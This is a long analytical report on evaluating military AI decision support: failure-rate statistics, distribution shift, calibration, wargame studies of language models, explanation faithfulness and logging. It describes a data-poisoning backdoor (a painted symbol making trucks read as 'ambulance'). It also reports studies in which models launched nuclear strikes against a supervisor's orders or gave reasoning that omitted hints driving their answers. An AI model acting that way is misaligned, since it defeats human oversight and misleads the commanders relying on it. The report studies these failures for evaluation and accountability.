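A test can easily include cases that are not independent. Three thousand video frames may come from only 30 flights, and frames from one flight share the same light, weather and terrain. If the detector tends to succeed or fail for a whole flight at a time, the test contains closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound on the detector's failure rate is about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

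The bound on the failure rate also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 150 of the 3,000 failure-free trials took place in fog, the testers can claim only that the failure rate in fog is no more than 2 per cent. A unit that fights in fog for a month should use that figure.

Updates also weaken the result, as Vasankari warned, because retraining a neural network can change its answers on cases the retraining was not meant to affect. If the supplier updates the model every month and the force wants to re-establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with new trials alone, the force needs about 100 failure-free trials a day. Simulators make that many trials possible, but the result then also depends on the assumption that the simulator resembles the war.

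### When the battlefield differs from the test

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with overhead images of floods. A model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily find them in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The paper also describes how models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Operators cannot always tell when a system is getting worse.

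Technology readiness levels, the usual military measure of maturity, can miss this problem. They run from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has succeeded in operations. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI model might reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Mechanical systems tend to fail in predictable and repeatable ways, so one demonstration reveals more about them. Browne and Bailey propose an additional readiness test with five criteria, including data quality and user training. One criterion, "justified confidence", requires error rates across many scenarios, including attempts to break the system. They do not say how many errors are acceptable, which they think depends on whether the system controls a weapon or only makes recommendations.

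More data would help, but wars produce little of the right kind. Probasco and colleagues note that a model for predicting uprisings has at most a few hundred past cases to learn from, and that an enemy hides its rarest and most valuable equipment. The available data is also uneven, since one platform may send a great many readings from a single area while a unit with poor communications sends very few. Developers can fill gaps with simulated data when they understand the mechanics, as they do for missiles and ships, and can check the simulation against real tests. They cannot check a simulated population in a comparable way. Probasco and colleagues cite a review which found that few tactical or operational models had ever been adequately validated unless they were based on physics.

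### Confidence figures that stop being true

Testers check calibration by grouping a system's outputs by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are right. A confidence figure that passes this check can become badly wrong if the base rate changes. Suppose half the objects in a test set are military objectives, so that developers have many examples of each kind. With the same detection and false-alarm rates as before, about 95 per cent of alerts on this set will be right, so the system can accurately display 95 per cent confidence for each alert. In the area with 100 objectives among 10,000 objects, it will still display 95 per cent, but only 15 per cent of alerts will be right. Developers could correct the figure if they knew the base rate in the new area.

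Probasco and colleagues suggest that the wording of the display also matters. A screen could show a 90 per cent chance of an uprising, or it could report that social unrest followed in 90 per cent of the cases where the same three indicators appeared. They prefer the second version because it describes past cases rather than predicting the future. It also allows the reader to ask how many cases there were. If the figure rests on 9 cases out of 10, the true rate could be little more than half.

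### Errors that an enemy chooses

The calculations so far assume that errors occur by chance, but an enemy looks for the inputs that cause them and supplies more. Suppose a detector missed 1 per cent of tanks in trials because they stood under a particular kind of netting. Once an enemy has bought enough of that netting, the detector will miss nearly all of the enemy's tanks, and the trial figure, though correct, will no longer predict the detector's error rate.

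In data poisoning, an adversary corrupts the data from which a model learns, whereas netting deceives a finished model. Suppose an enemy posts a few hundred pictures on public websites of military trucks with a small painted symbol, each captioned "ambulance". A developer who collects those pictures may produce a model that recognises ordinary trucks perfectly but mistakes any truck with the symbol for an ambulance. Three thousand trials would not reveal this unless one of the test trucks carried the symbol. If the test pictures came from the same websites, "ambulance" would even be scored as the correct answer. Test pictures from a separate, guarded source would prevent that scoring error, but they would still not reveal the fault if none of them showed the symbol.

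Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* explains why the danger grows with the amount of data. Decision-support systems are generally more useful when they combine military intelligence with commercial and public information, but outsiders can tamper with public information more easily. AI also makes forged documents and synthetic images easier to produce. The article describes how the American military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after a system that drew on both signals intelligence and open sources had led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. It uses the case to illustrate the risk of mixing sources, which exists even when nobody has planted false information. It is hard to know how often enemies have poisoned a fielded system, since the victims have little reason to announce it.

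### What CSET would have commanders do

Probasco and colleagues make five recommendations for people and organisations. Commanders should set criteria for when and where a unit may use a system, and be ready to withdraw it. Operators should study the system, practise with it and, if it supports lethal decisions, possibly pass an examination. Leaders should frequently, or even continuously, certify each unit's ability to use the system. Each unit should have an AI safety officer. Units should record errors and harm and share at least some of the reports outside the military.

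The later CSET report keeps this list with some changes. The safety officer becomes a "Responsible AI Officer", who also reports incidents to a higher authority. Commanders should prepare their forces to adjust the software's settings as conditions and their risk tolerance change.

Criteria for deployment may stop a headquarters in Germany from adopting a model that has only worked in Houston, and repeated certification replaces out-of-date evidence. Adjusting the settings is risky. For example, a lower alert threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so the figures in the test report no longer apply. Records are also incomplete. A log will contain all 585 alerts from the earlier example but not the 10 missed objectives, and the unit learns which alerts were false only if somebody checks them.

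Probasco and colleagues are most worried about products built on language models that suppliers present as a general "battle buddy". A single assistant may identify units, search the literature, analyse intelligence, propose courses of action and send commands to a drone. Each task needs its own tests. To claim fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 on each of the five, a supplier would need about 15,000 trials without a failure, assuming that testers could recognise a failure in every task.

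Testers often can't judge advice on courses of action by checking whether it is correct. Probasco and colleagues retell the story of Croesus, who asked an oracle whether he should attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the empire he destroyed was his own. A tester would have had to mark the oracle's answer correct, even though it led Croesus to defeat. Researchers who test the strategic advice of language models therefore measure how far the models escalate a conflict, whether they give the same answer when asked again, and how their choices compare with those of people.

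### Language models in simulated crises

Many later studies follow the design of a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues, in which one language model played all eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, and another model worked out the consequences. The researchers scored every action, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models tested escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one without the usual training to produce outputs that people rate highly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones and that nuclear strikes were rare.

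Another early test, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), collected free-form answers from five models. Their answers to the same crisis differed in meaning far more than a change of wording could explain.

Those models are now several generations old. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to see whether users could make it escalate less. When they lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, from 1 to 0.01, the average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 3.33. When they instead prompted the model to consider de-escalation before acting, the score fell to 2.76 and the model launched no nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

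That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Each version of the test consisted of ten games, and ten games without a nuclear strike are compatible with an underlying rate of about one strike in every four games. The score also counts only escalation, so a country that disarmed while its neighbour invaded would score well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. They do establish that adding fewer than fifty words can halve the score, which helps a careful user but makes it harder to describe the model's behaviour in general.

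The concern persists with newer and larger models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises a 2025 test of 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and o1, in which some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied targeting by running 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and counting attacks on civilian objects. All three models made such attacks, with Llama averaging 3.47 per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm late in a crisis than at the start. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. He tested publicly available versions and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for the military would behave.

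In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The available actions included eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them.

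GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline because it was so restrained. When the scenario set a final turn, it won 75 per cent of games, and its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which runs to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. A tester who had seen only games without deadlines would have judged the model cautious. Payne admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. The briefings also contributed to the escalation, since they told the models that one leader was unpredictable and, in some scenarios, that the opportunity might not come again. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it was because of such a replacement.

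A still more artificial test found that a small change to the prompt can change a model's decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for the last move in a board game. One country has nuclear weapons, the other cannot retaliate, and launching always wins. The prompt does not mention civilians or ethics. When the nuclear-armed country was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs. It launched in 37 per cent when the added instruction was to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

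The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used 151 written scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons instead of games. It put different real countries in the role of decision-maker and asked eight models every question five times, with the options in random order. In the crisis scenarios, two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM, chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 and 23 per cent of answers respectively. Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model chose nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its answers.

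GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so its results can be set side by side.

| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A single multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A long game against another model | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A game with a fixed last turn | Every game |
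| Touchent | The last move of a game in which launching always wins | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

The model faced different problems, so the figures do not contradict one another. But none of them measures GPT-5.2's tendency to recommend nuclear use, because each depends mostly on the design of the test.

### The same question asked five times

The repeated runs by Jensen and colleagues are the most direct evidence on reliability, because consistency can be measured without knowing the right answer. If five duty officers each submitted the same set of crisis files to the same model, all five would receive the same recommendation for only 43 per cent of the files, on average across the eight models. For 24 per cent of the files, at least one officer would receive a nuclear option while another received a non-nuclear one.

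The models differ widely in consistency. Gemini's five answers agreed for 72 per cent of crisis prompts, and DeepSeek's for 25 per cent. Gemini also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, so its consistency is no sign of restraint. Jensen and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 1. A lower setting would probably have made the answers agree more often, but it would not have made the recommendations better founded.

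Some changes in the answers may be reasonable. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and good advice might reflect them. A change in the answer is harder to defend when only the order of the options has changed.

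### Comparisons with people

Instability would matter less if human experts were just as unstable. The main comparison with experts is still *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which gave the same American–Chinese crisis to national-security experts and to language models. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or simply state what the team would do. The simulated players also failed to reflect differences in the real players' backgrounds. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with their models' answers and list this comparison as future work.

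*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with students who had played four crisis simulations in American university courses. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. In the second round, Gemini and ChatGPT, at 33 per cent, did at best modestly better than chance, and Mistral, at 16 per cent, did no better than chance.

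Part of the fall in agreement arises because one of the four simulations, about a wildfire, had the highest agreement but only one round, so it raised only the first-round average. Solopova and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that models and people diverge as a crisis develops. The study also did not measure how often different groups of students agreed with each other. If two groups playing Canada would have agreed only 40 per cent of the time, a model that agreed with one of them 54 per cent of the time would be very close to human.

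### What a simulated crisis cannot show about a fielded system

These percentages are not reliability figures in the sense used for the detector, because testers cannot sample future crises as they can sample vehicles from a region where the army expects to fight. The model recommended a nuclear option in 23 per cent of the scenarios that two experts wrote, but its rate in real crises could be different.

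The options offered also limit what a model can recommend. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 19 per cent of crisis answers and 39 per cent of the others. In arms control, where the original options were to cooperate or refuse, every model that rejected both options proposed conditional cooperation, as a staff officer often would.

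A fielded system also differs from the model inside it. The supplier adds instructions, classified documents, search tools and perhaps further training, and Jensen and colleagues warn that any of these may change the model's behaviour. The changes could make it safer, as Elbaum and Panter's prompt did, or more dangerous, as a badly worded deadline might. Most of the simulations also let the model act as the head of a government, whereas an AI-DSS advises a person who may reject the advice. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) proposes running wargames with human players dozens or hundreds of times, giving AI advice to some teams and not others. Such games could show whether escalatory advice produces escalatory decisions, which games between models can't show.

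Researchers can also test models on real events, whose outcomes eventually become known. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models to assess a war while it was going on. After damage to Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, the models generally rated nuclear threats as much more likely than nuclear use. They disagreed about whether Iran would formally leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gemini 3.1 Flash rated the fighting as likely to lead to withdrawal, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned that the diplomatic consequences would deter the government. Such forecasts can be scored later, but one war provides few independent trials, and a model that forecasts well may still recommend a bad response.

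Simulations are better at disproving claims than at supporting them. A supplier's claim that its system gives consistent advice is false if the system recommends a blockade in one run and a nuclear threat in another when given the same file. A headquarters can test its own system this way, with its own instructions and documents, by submitting one file several times and changing only details that should not matter, such as the order of the options. If the recommendation changes, it depends on something other than the facts in the file. The staff still have to check whether a consistent recommendation is sound.

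## Tests of explanations

One way to check a recommendation is to examine the reasons given with it. Developers can produce these reasons in several ways, and researchers can test how accurately they reflect what produced the output.

### Six explanations of one nomination

Suppose a system nominates a lorry parked behind a farm as a mobile rocket launcher. It has a radar image of the lorry and a phone call intercepted nearby. It scores the lorry at 80 out of 100, and the force treats anything above 70 as a possible target. The analyst might see any of these displays, depending on the explanation method.

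| Method | What the analyst would see |
|---|---|
| Directly interpretable model | Start at 10; longer than nine metres, +30; raised load bed, +20; call nearby mentions loading, +20; total 80 |
| Feature attribution | Radar image, +45; phone call, +25 |
| Image heat map | The radar image with a red patch over the back of the lorry |
| Counterfactual | "Without the call, the score would be 40" |
| Cited source reports | A two-sentence summary with a link to the transcript of the call |
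| Written reasoning | A paragraph that starts from the lorry's length, brings in the call and concludes that the lorry is a launcher |

In the interpretable model, the points table shows the whole calculation. Developers choose the items and fit the points to past cases, and the software adds up the points. The other methods are for models whose calculations people cannot follow.

Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. A popular version uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The software adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one raises the score, and averages the results over every possible order. Suppose the model gives the lorry a score of 10 with neither input, 40 with the image alone, 20 with the call alone and 80 with both. If the image comes first, it adds 30 and the call adds 40. If the call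 comes first, it adds 10 and the image adds 60. The averages are 45 for the image and 25 for the call, which together account for the rise from 10 to 80.

For any number of inputs n, the Shapley value of input i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, v(S) is the model's score with only those inputs, and the sum runs over every such set. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. Thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations, so software such as SHAP usually estimates the values.

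The call adds 10 points on its own and 40 when the image is there, so the model uses it mainly as confirmation of the image. An analyst might want to know this, but the averages don't show it, because the call's average of 25 matches neither case.

A heat map shows which parts of an image affected the score. The simplest kind calculates, for each pixel, how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Integrated gradients repeats this calculation while fading the image in from a blank one, and adds up the results. Grad-CAM, another common method, uses a late layer of the network, where each value summarises a larger patch of the image, so it marks regions rather than single pixels.

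To find a counterfactual, the software changes the input and reruns the model, looking for a small change that would take the score below the threshold. For citations, a search program finds reports and passes them to a language model, which writes a summary and links its sentences to the reports. A language model generates written reasoning before its answer, in the same way as any other text, and nothing in the process checks that reasoning against the computation that leads to the answer.

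### Removing the supposed cause

If the call raised the lorry's score, removing the call should lower it. Most tests of faithfulness use this idea, but they measure the drop in different ways. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after removing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those inputs. For the lorry, removing the image lowers the score by 60 points, and keeping only the image lowers it by 40. Neither figure matches the 45 points in the attribution, although all three are correct. Shapley values add up to the score by construction, so the match is not evidence of faithfulness.

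Attributions often partly pass such tests. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), a civilian test on six models that predict how goods travel, removed the five inputs that SHAP ranked highest for each prediction. This changed 22.5 per cent of the predictions, while removing five random inputs changed 5.2 per cent. SHAP had therefore found inputs that mattered, but most predictions stayed the same without them, perhaps because other inputs carried the same information.

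SHAP did less well in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which tested it on features inside a language model using 100 pairs of texts that differed by one edit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying the affected features when the edit inserted something and 0.52 when it removed something. One small test on text isn't conclusive, but it is a reason for caution when a nomination may depend on something missing from the file, such as any sign of children near the farm.

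A tester who removes part of an image must put something in its place, because an image model needs a complete image to run. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the choice of replacement strongly affects which attribution method appears most faithful. In a radar image, for example, blacking out an area adds what looks like a radar shadow, and shadows help to identify vehicles. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) write in *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* that Shapley methods assume independent inputs, which makes their explanations invalid for data as complex as radar images.

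A realistic edit avoids part of this problem. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for odd behaviour in language models and investigates it by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the program renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled the model. An investigation takes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about one or two dollars. A headquarters could test the lorry nomination in the same way by replacing the call with an ordinary one about a hay delivery.

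Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. They gave the tools' output to another AI model, which predicted whether a given edit would change the first model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions, even though all three had helped researchers find behaviours deliberately trained into models. For now, running the edit is more dependable than using these tools to predict its effect. But running the edit shows only what changes the output, so it would not reveal that the call behind the lorry's score had been mistranslated.

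### Heat maps that look right

A heat map can put a red patch over the lorry without reflecting what the model has learned, so an analyst may wrongly conclude that the model used the right part of the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, and compared the heat maps from before and after. Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed, so they could not have been describing what the network had learned. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any learning. Integrated gradients still showed the shape of a bird after the researchers had randomised several layers. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the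 weights were randomised.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that sanity-check results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the answer, so failing on one task does not prove a method useless on all tasks. Passing shows that the map depends on the model, but not that it marks the right cause.

Attribution has been more useful for finding faults before a system enters service. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied eight networks that identify ten types of military target in radar images. The networks correctly identified the target in 93 to 98 per cent of test images. The researchers divided each image into target, shadow and background and calculated Shapley values for each region. The background, which was grassland,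 accounted for 27 to 50 per cent of the attribution. The most accurate network relied most on the background, which accounted for 50 per cent of its attribution, compared with 27 per cent for the target.

The grass helped because the researchers who made the images in the 1990s had photographed each type of target in its own surroundings, and the test images came from similar scenes. When Li and colleagues varied the background's brightness so that it no longer matched the target type, the networks relied on the background less, though the larger ones still used its texture. The accuracy figures did not show this reliance. Such a network could immediately lose much of its accuracy if a force moved it from grassland to desert.

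Heat maps can also help expose an attack. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) added false reflections to radar images to deceive three classifiers, then checked whether heat maps marked the false reflections. The 10-pixel maps marked 24 to 74 per cent of them, and the 50-pixel maps marked 55 to 91 per cent. Larger maps also mark more genuine reflections, which the analyst has to tell apart from the false ones.

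### Source reports and written reasons

A link to a report lets an analyst check that the report exists and supports the sentence, which is more than a heat map offers. It does not show that the system used the report, or used it well. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave language models tasks based on sources whose content they tended to dispute. In 65 per cent of its reasoning texts, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without saying so. An analyst may well want software to discount a doubtful report, but the display then has to show that the report was treated as doubtful.

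Models may also discount the wrong reports. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models responded to how methodical a source sounded and gave it almost the same weight whether its statistics were valid or impossible. Letting the models reason first made no difference. A model could therefore cite a forged report as credible if it used the proper format.

The usual test of written reasoning is to plant a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints were a professor's opinion, others a claim that the model had already chosen that answer in an earlier conversation, and others a stolen answer key. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average it did so in 70 per cent of cases, ranging from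 40 per cent for the worst model to 90 per cent for the best. The rate was 79 per cent for the stolen answer key, 54 per cent for the professor's opinion and 36 per cent for the earlier answer. In a headquarters, the professor's opinion would resemble a note that the brigade commander already suspects a launcher, and the earlier answer would resemble an assessment left by the previous shift.

These percentages depend heavily on the marking method. The 70 per cent comes from an AI judge that assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A looser method, which first searched for words such as "professor", gave 83 per cent for the same cases, and for the professor hint it gave 97 per cent instead of 54. Young also ran each question only once with each hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the reasoning to acknowledge. *CRoS* (2026)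 reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They took reasoning texts that failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, so the text contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint. When one model answered each question 16 times with the professor hint, it mentioned the hint at least once for about nine in ten questions. Taking more samples did not produce any mention of hints hidden in formatting.

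The distinction matters to researchers who want to know how models work, but much less to an analyst with one explanation on the screen. If the paragraph about the lorry leaves out the commander's note for either reason, the analyst will miss it.

Even a complete text of a model's reasoning would not show which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured each step's effect on mathematics problems by stopping a model after the step, letting it finish 50 times and counting how often it reached the same answer. In one solution, two steps began by raising a possible mistake. One had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other raised it from 52 to 94 per cent. AI judges that read the text picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible. The models were small,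 and mathematics is unlike intelligence work, but an analyst who reads a page of reasoning must also judge which steps mattered, and has less time to do it.

### Whether to use only models that people can read

These tests are all necessary because the explanation is separate from the model. An explanation added to an opaque model has to simplify it, and the user can't tell where the simplification is wrong. Advocates of interpretable models would avoid this problem by using only such models for high-stakes decisions. A points table, for example, is both the model and its explanation. A legal adviser can read it before the war and strike out an unlawful item, such as points for being a man of military age, and an analyst who knows that the "call" was a radio play can subtract 20 points.

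A common objection to rule-based tools is that they are less accurate for some tasks. The ICRC notes that they are less useful for complex assessments, where nobody can list all the variables. Nobody has written a good scoring table for recognising a lorry from raw pixels or translating a dialect. Radar recognition used to depend on handcrafted rules, and *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) reports that deep learning has made it more accurate.

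A readable model may lose less accuracy than test results suggest. If an opaque network is right 98 per cent of the time partly because it relies on the grass in the images, a readable model that ignores the grass might score 93 per cent on the same test and still do better in another country. The comparison should use images from places that neither model has seen. It should also include the people who use the models, since a less accurate model can lead to fewer mistaken attacks if its users catch more of its errors. Only experiments with users can establish whether they do.

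A force can use an opaque model for one part of a system and a readable one for another. For example, an opaque network could measure the lorry in the image, and a points table could combine that measurement with the call. The analyst can then check the measurement against the picture and read how the table gets from these facts to "launcher", which is the inference that is hardest to check by looking. Engineers are also trying to make image models easier to follow. *EMWaveNet* (2024) bases a radar recogniser on the physics of electromagnetic waves, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier whose heat maps, unlike those of Guided Backpropagation, change greatly when researchers randomise its weights. For a system that scores people from a short list of facts, the case for an opaque model is weak unless the supplier can show a large gain in accuracy. A points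 table can still be wrong when it is readable. If it adds three points for each phone call to a fighter, it will wrongly give the fighter's brother a high score.

### What military projects have measured

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has given Charles River Analytics, an American contractor, $1.8 million for RELAX, a project that aims to explain software that learns strategies by trial and error (deep reinforcement learning). According to the company's *New AI framework aims to bring explainability to autonomous decision-making*, the team is compiling a dictionary of concepts that operators understand, linking the software's internal decisions to those concepts, and building a display that shows which factors mattered and what the software predicts will happen next. The company says it expects the framework to increase operators' trust and help with mission planning.

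JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025), an article based on a podcast interview with the project's lead scientist, Jeff Druce, describes a test in which his team gave users scenarios that the software handled well or badly. The team asked users what drove the software's decisions and graded their replies against the known answers. According to Druce, users who saw explanations understood the software better, made better choices about when to deploy it and trusted it more, all by statistically significant margins. The article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers cannot tell whether the gains were large enough to matter. The improvement in deployment choices is the most valuable finding, because more trust is a benefit only when the software is reliable. EXTRA, a three-million-dollar project for the US Navy, has similar aims, but Charles River Analytics' announcement of it describes only what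 the project is expected to achieve and reports no results.

Perdriau, Burnett and Fern have adapted the after-action review, which armed forces use to assess how people performed, into a fixed procedure for assessing an AI agent. They did so because people who assess the same agent in their own ways may reach quite different verdicts.

### What a log must contain

An explanation given at the moment of decision should point the analyst to something worth checking. "Without the call, the score would be 40" is a good example because it directs the analyst to the recording of the call. An investigator a year later needs the recording, the translation and the software that scored them, and has time to examine all of it. For someone to reconstruct the lorry nomination, a log would need at least the following.

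| Record | What an investigator can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings, threshold and any standing instructions | Whether the same software would nominate the lorry again |
| The original image and audio, and every translation | Whether the error arose before the scoring |
| The reports the search returned, as they read that day | What the language model had to work with |
| The score, the explanation on the screen and any hidden reasoning text | What the system produced, and what the visible explanation left out |
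| The items the analyst opened, with times | What the analyst had seen before passing the nomination on |
| Who approved, changed or refused it, why, and what else they knew | Who decided, and on what grounds |
| The result of the strike and any later correction | Whether the nomination was right |

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined about 10,500 cases in which a model's answer had followed a hint. The study searched both the hidden reasoning text and the answer shown to the user for words connected with the hint. In 55 per cent of cases the words appeared only in the reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A log that kept only the answers would have lost this evidence. In another 12 per cent of cases the words appeared in neither text, so even a full log of what a model wrote can miss a cause.

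Investigators can find some of those causes if the log lets them run the nomination again. They can remove the commander's note, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the lorry still scores 80. A language model may answer differently each time, so they would have to run the nomination many times with and without the note and compare the results. This requires a working copy of the old model. A force that rents its model from a supplier will have one only if the contract obliges the supplier to keep it.

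The log should also keep explanations that turn out to be false. An analyst who approved the lorry because of a convincing but false explanation on the screen is in a different position from one who never read the explanation. The ICRC already expects these systems to make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce. Because the log may incriminate the unit that keeps it, an outside authority should immediately receive a copy that the unit cannot alter.

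## Experiments on how people use machine advice

An analyst who has read an explanation still has to accept or reject the nomination, so the accuracy that matters to a headquarters is that of the analyst's decisions. It depends partly on the software and partly on how people treat its advice. If each case has only two possible answers, such as "target" and "not a target", then:

final accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c

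Here, a is the share of advice that is right, u is the share of right advice that people overturn, and c is the share of wrong advice that they correct. The first term is the share of all advice that is right and that people keep, and the second is the share that is wrong and that they correct.

The table compares an opaque system with a less accurate one that explains its advice. The numbers are illustrative, and the last column assumes that every piece of advice is a nomination to attack.

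| System | a | u | c | Final accuracy | Wrong nominations accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 96% | 2% | 10% | 94.5% | 36 |
| Explained | 93% | 2% | 50% | 94.6% | 35 |
| Explained, but people catch fewer errors | 93% | 2% | 30% | 93.2% | 49 |

With these figures, the explained system matches the opaque one only if people catch about 48 per cent of its errors.

The opaque system would be more accurate without a reviewer. Out of 1,000 nominations, the reviewer catches 4 of the 40 wrong ones and rejects 19 of the 960 right ones, which lowers accuracy from 96 to 94.5 per cent. A reviewer raises accuracy only when c/u is greater than a/(1 − a), where c is the share of wrong nominations the reviewer catches, u is the share of right ones the reviewer rejects, and a is the system's accuracy without review. At 96 per cent accuracy, c has to be more than 24 times u. A force might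 still keep the reviewer, because preventing four mistaken attacks may matter more than losing 19 targets.

Automation bias lowers c and algorithm aversion raises u, and both have led to deaths. In 2003, faults in the Patriot's automated identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) notes that established practice had favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

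The terms of the formula also affect one another. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A supplier who improves a may therefore lower c, because users who rarely see errors stop looking for them.

### The same aircraft test for the public and for cadets

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft on a screen belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture and some of the aircraft's features hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and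 training. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

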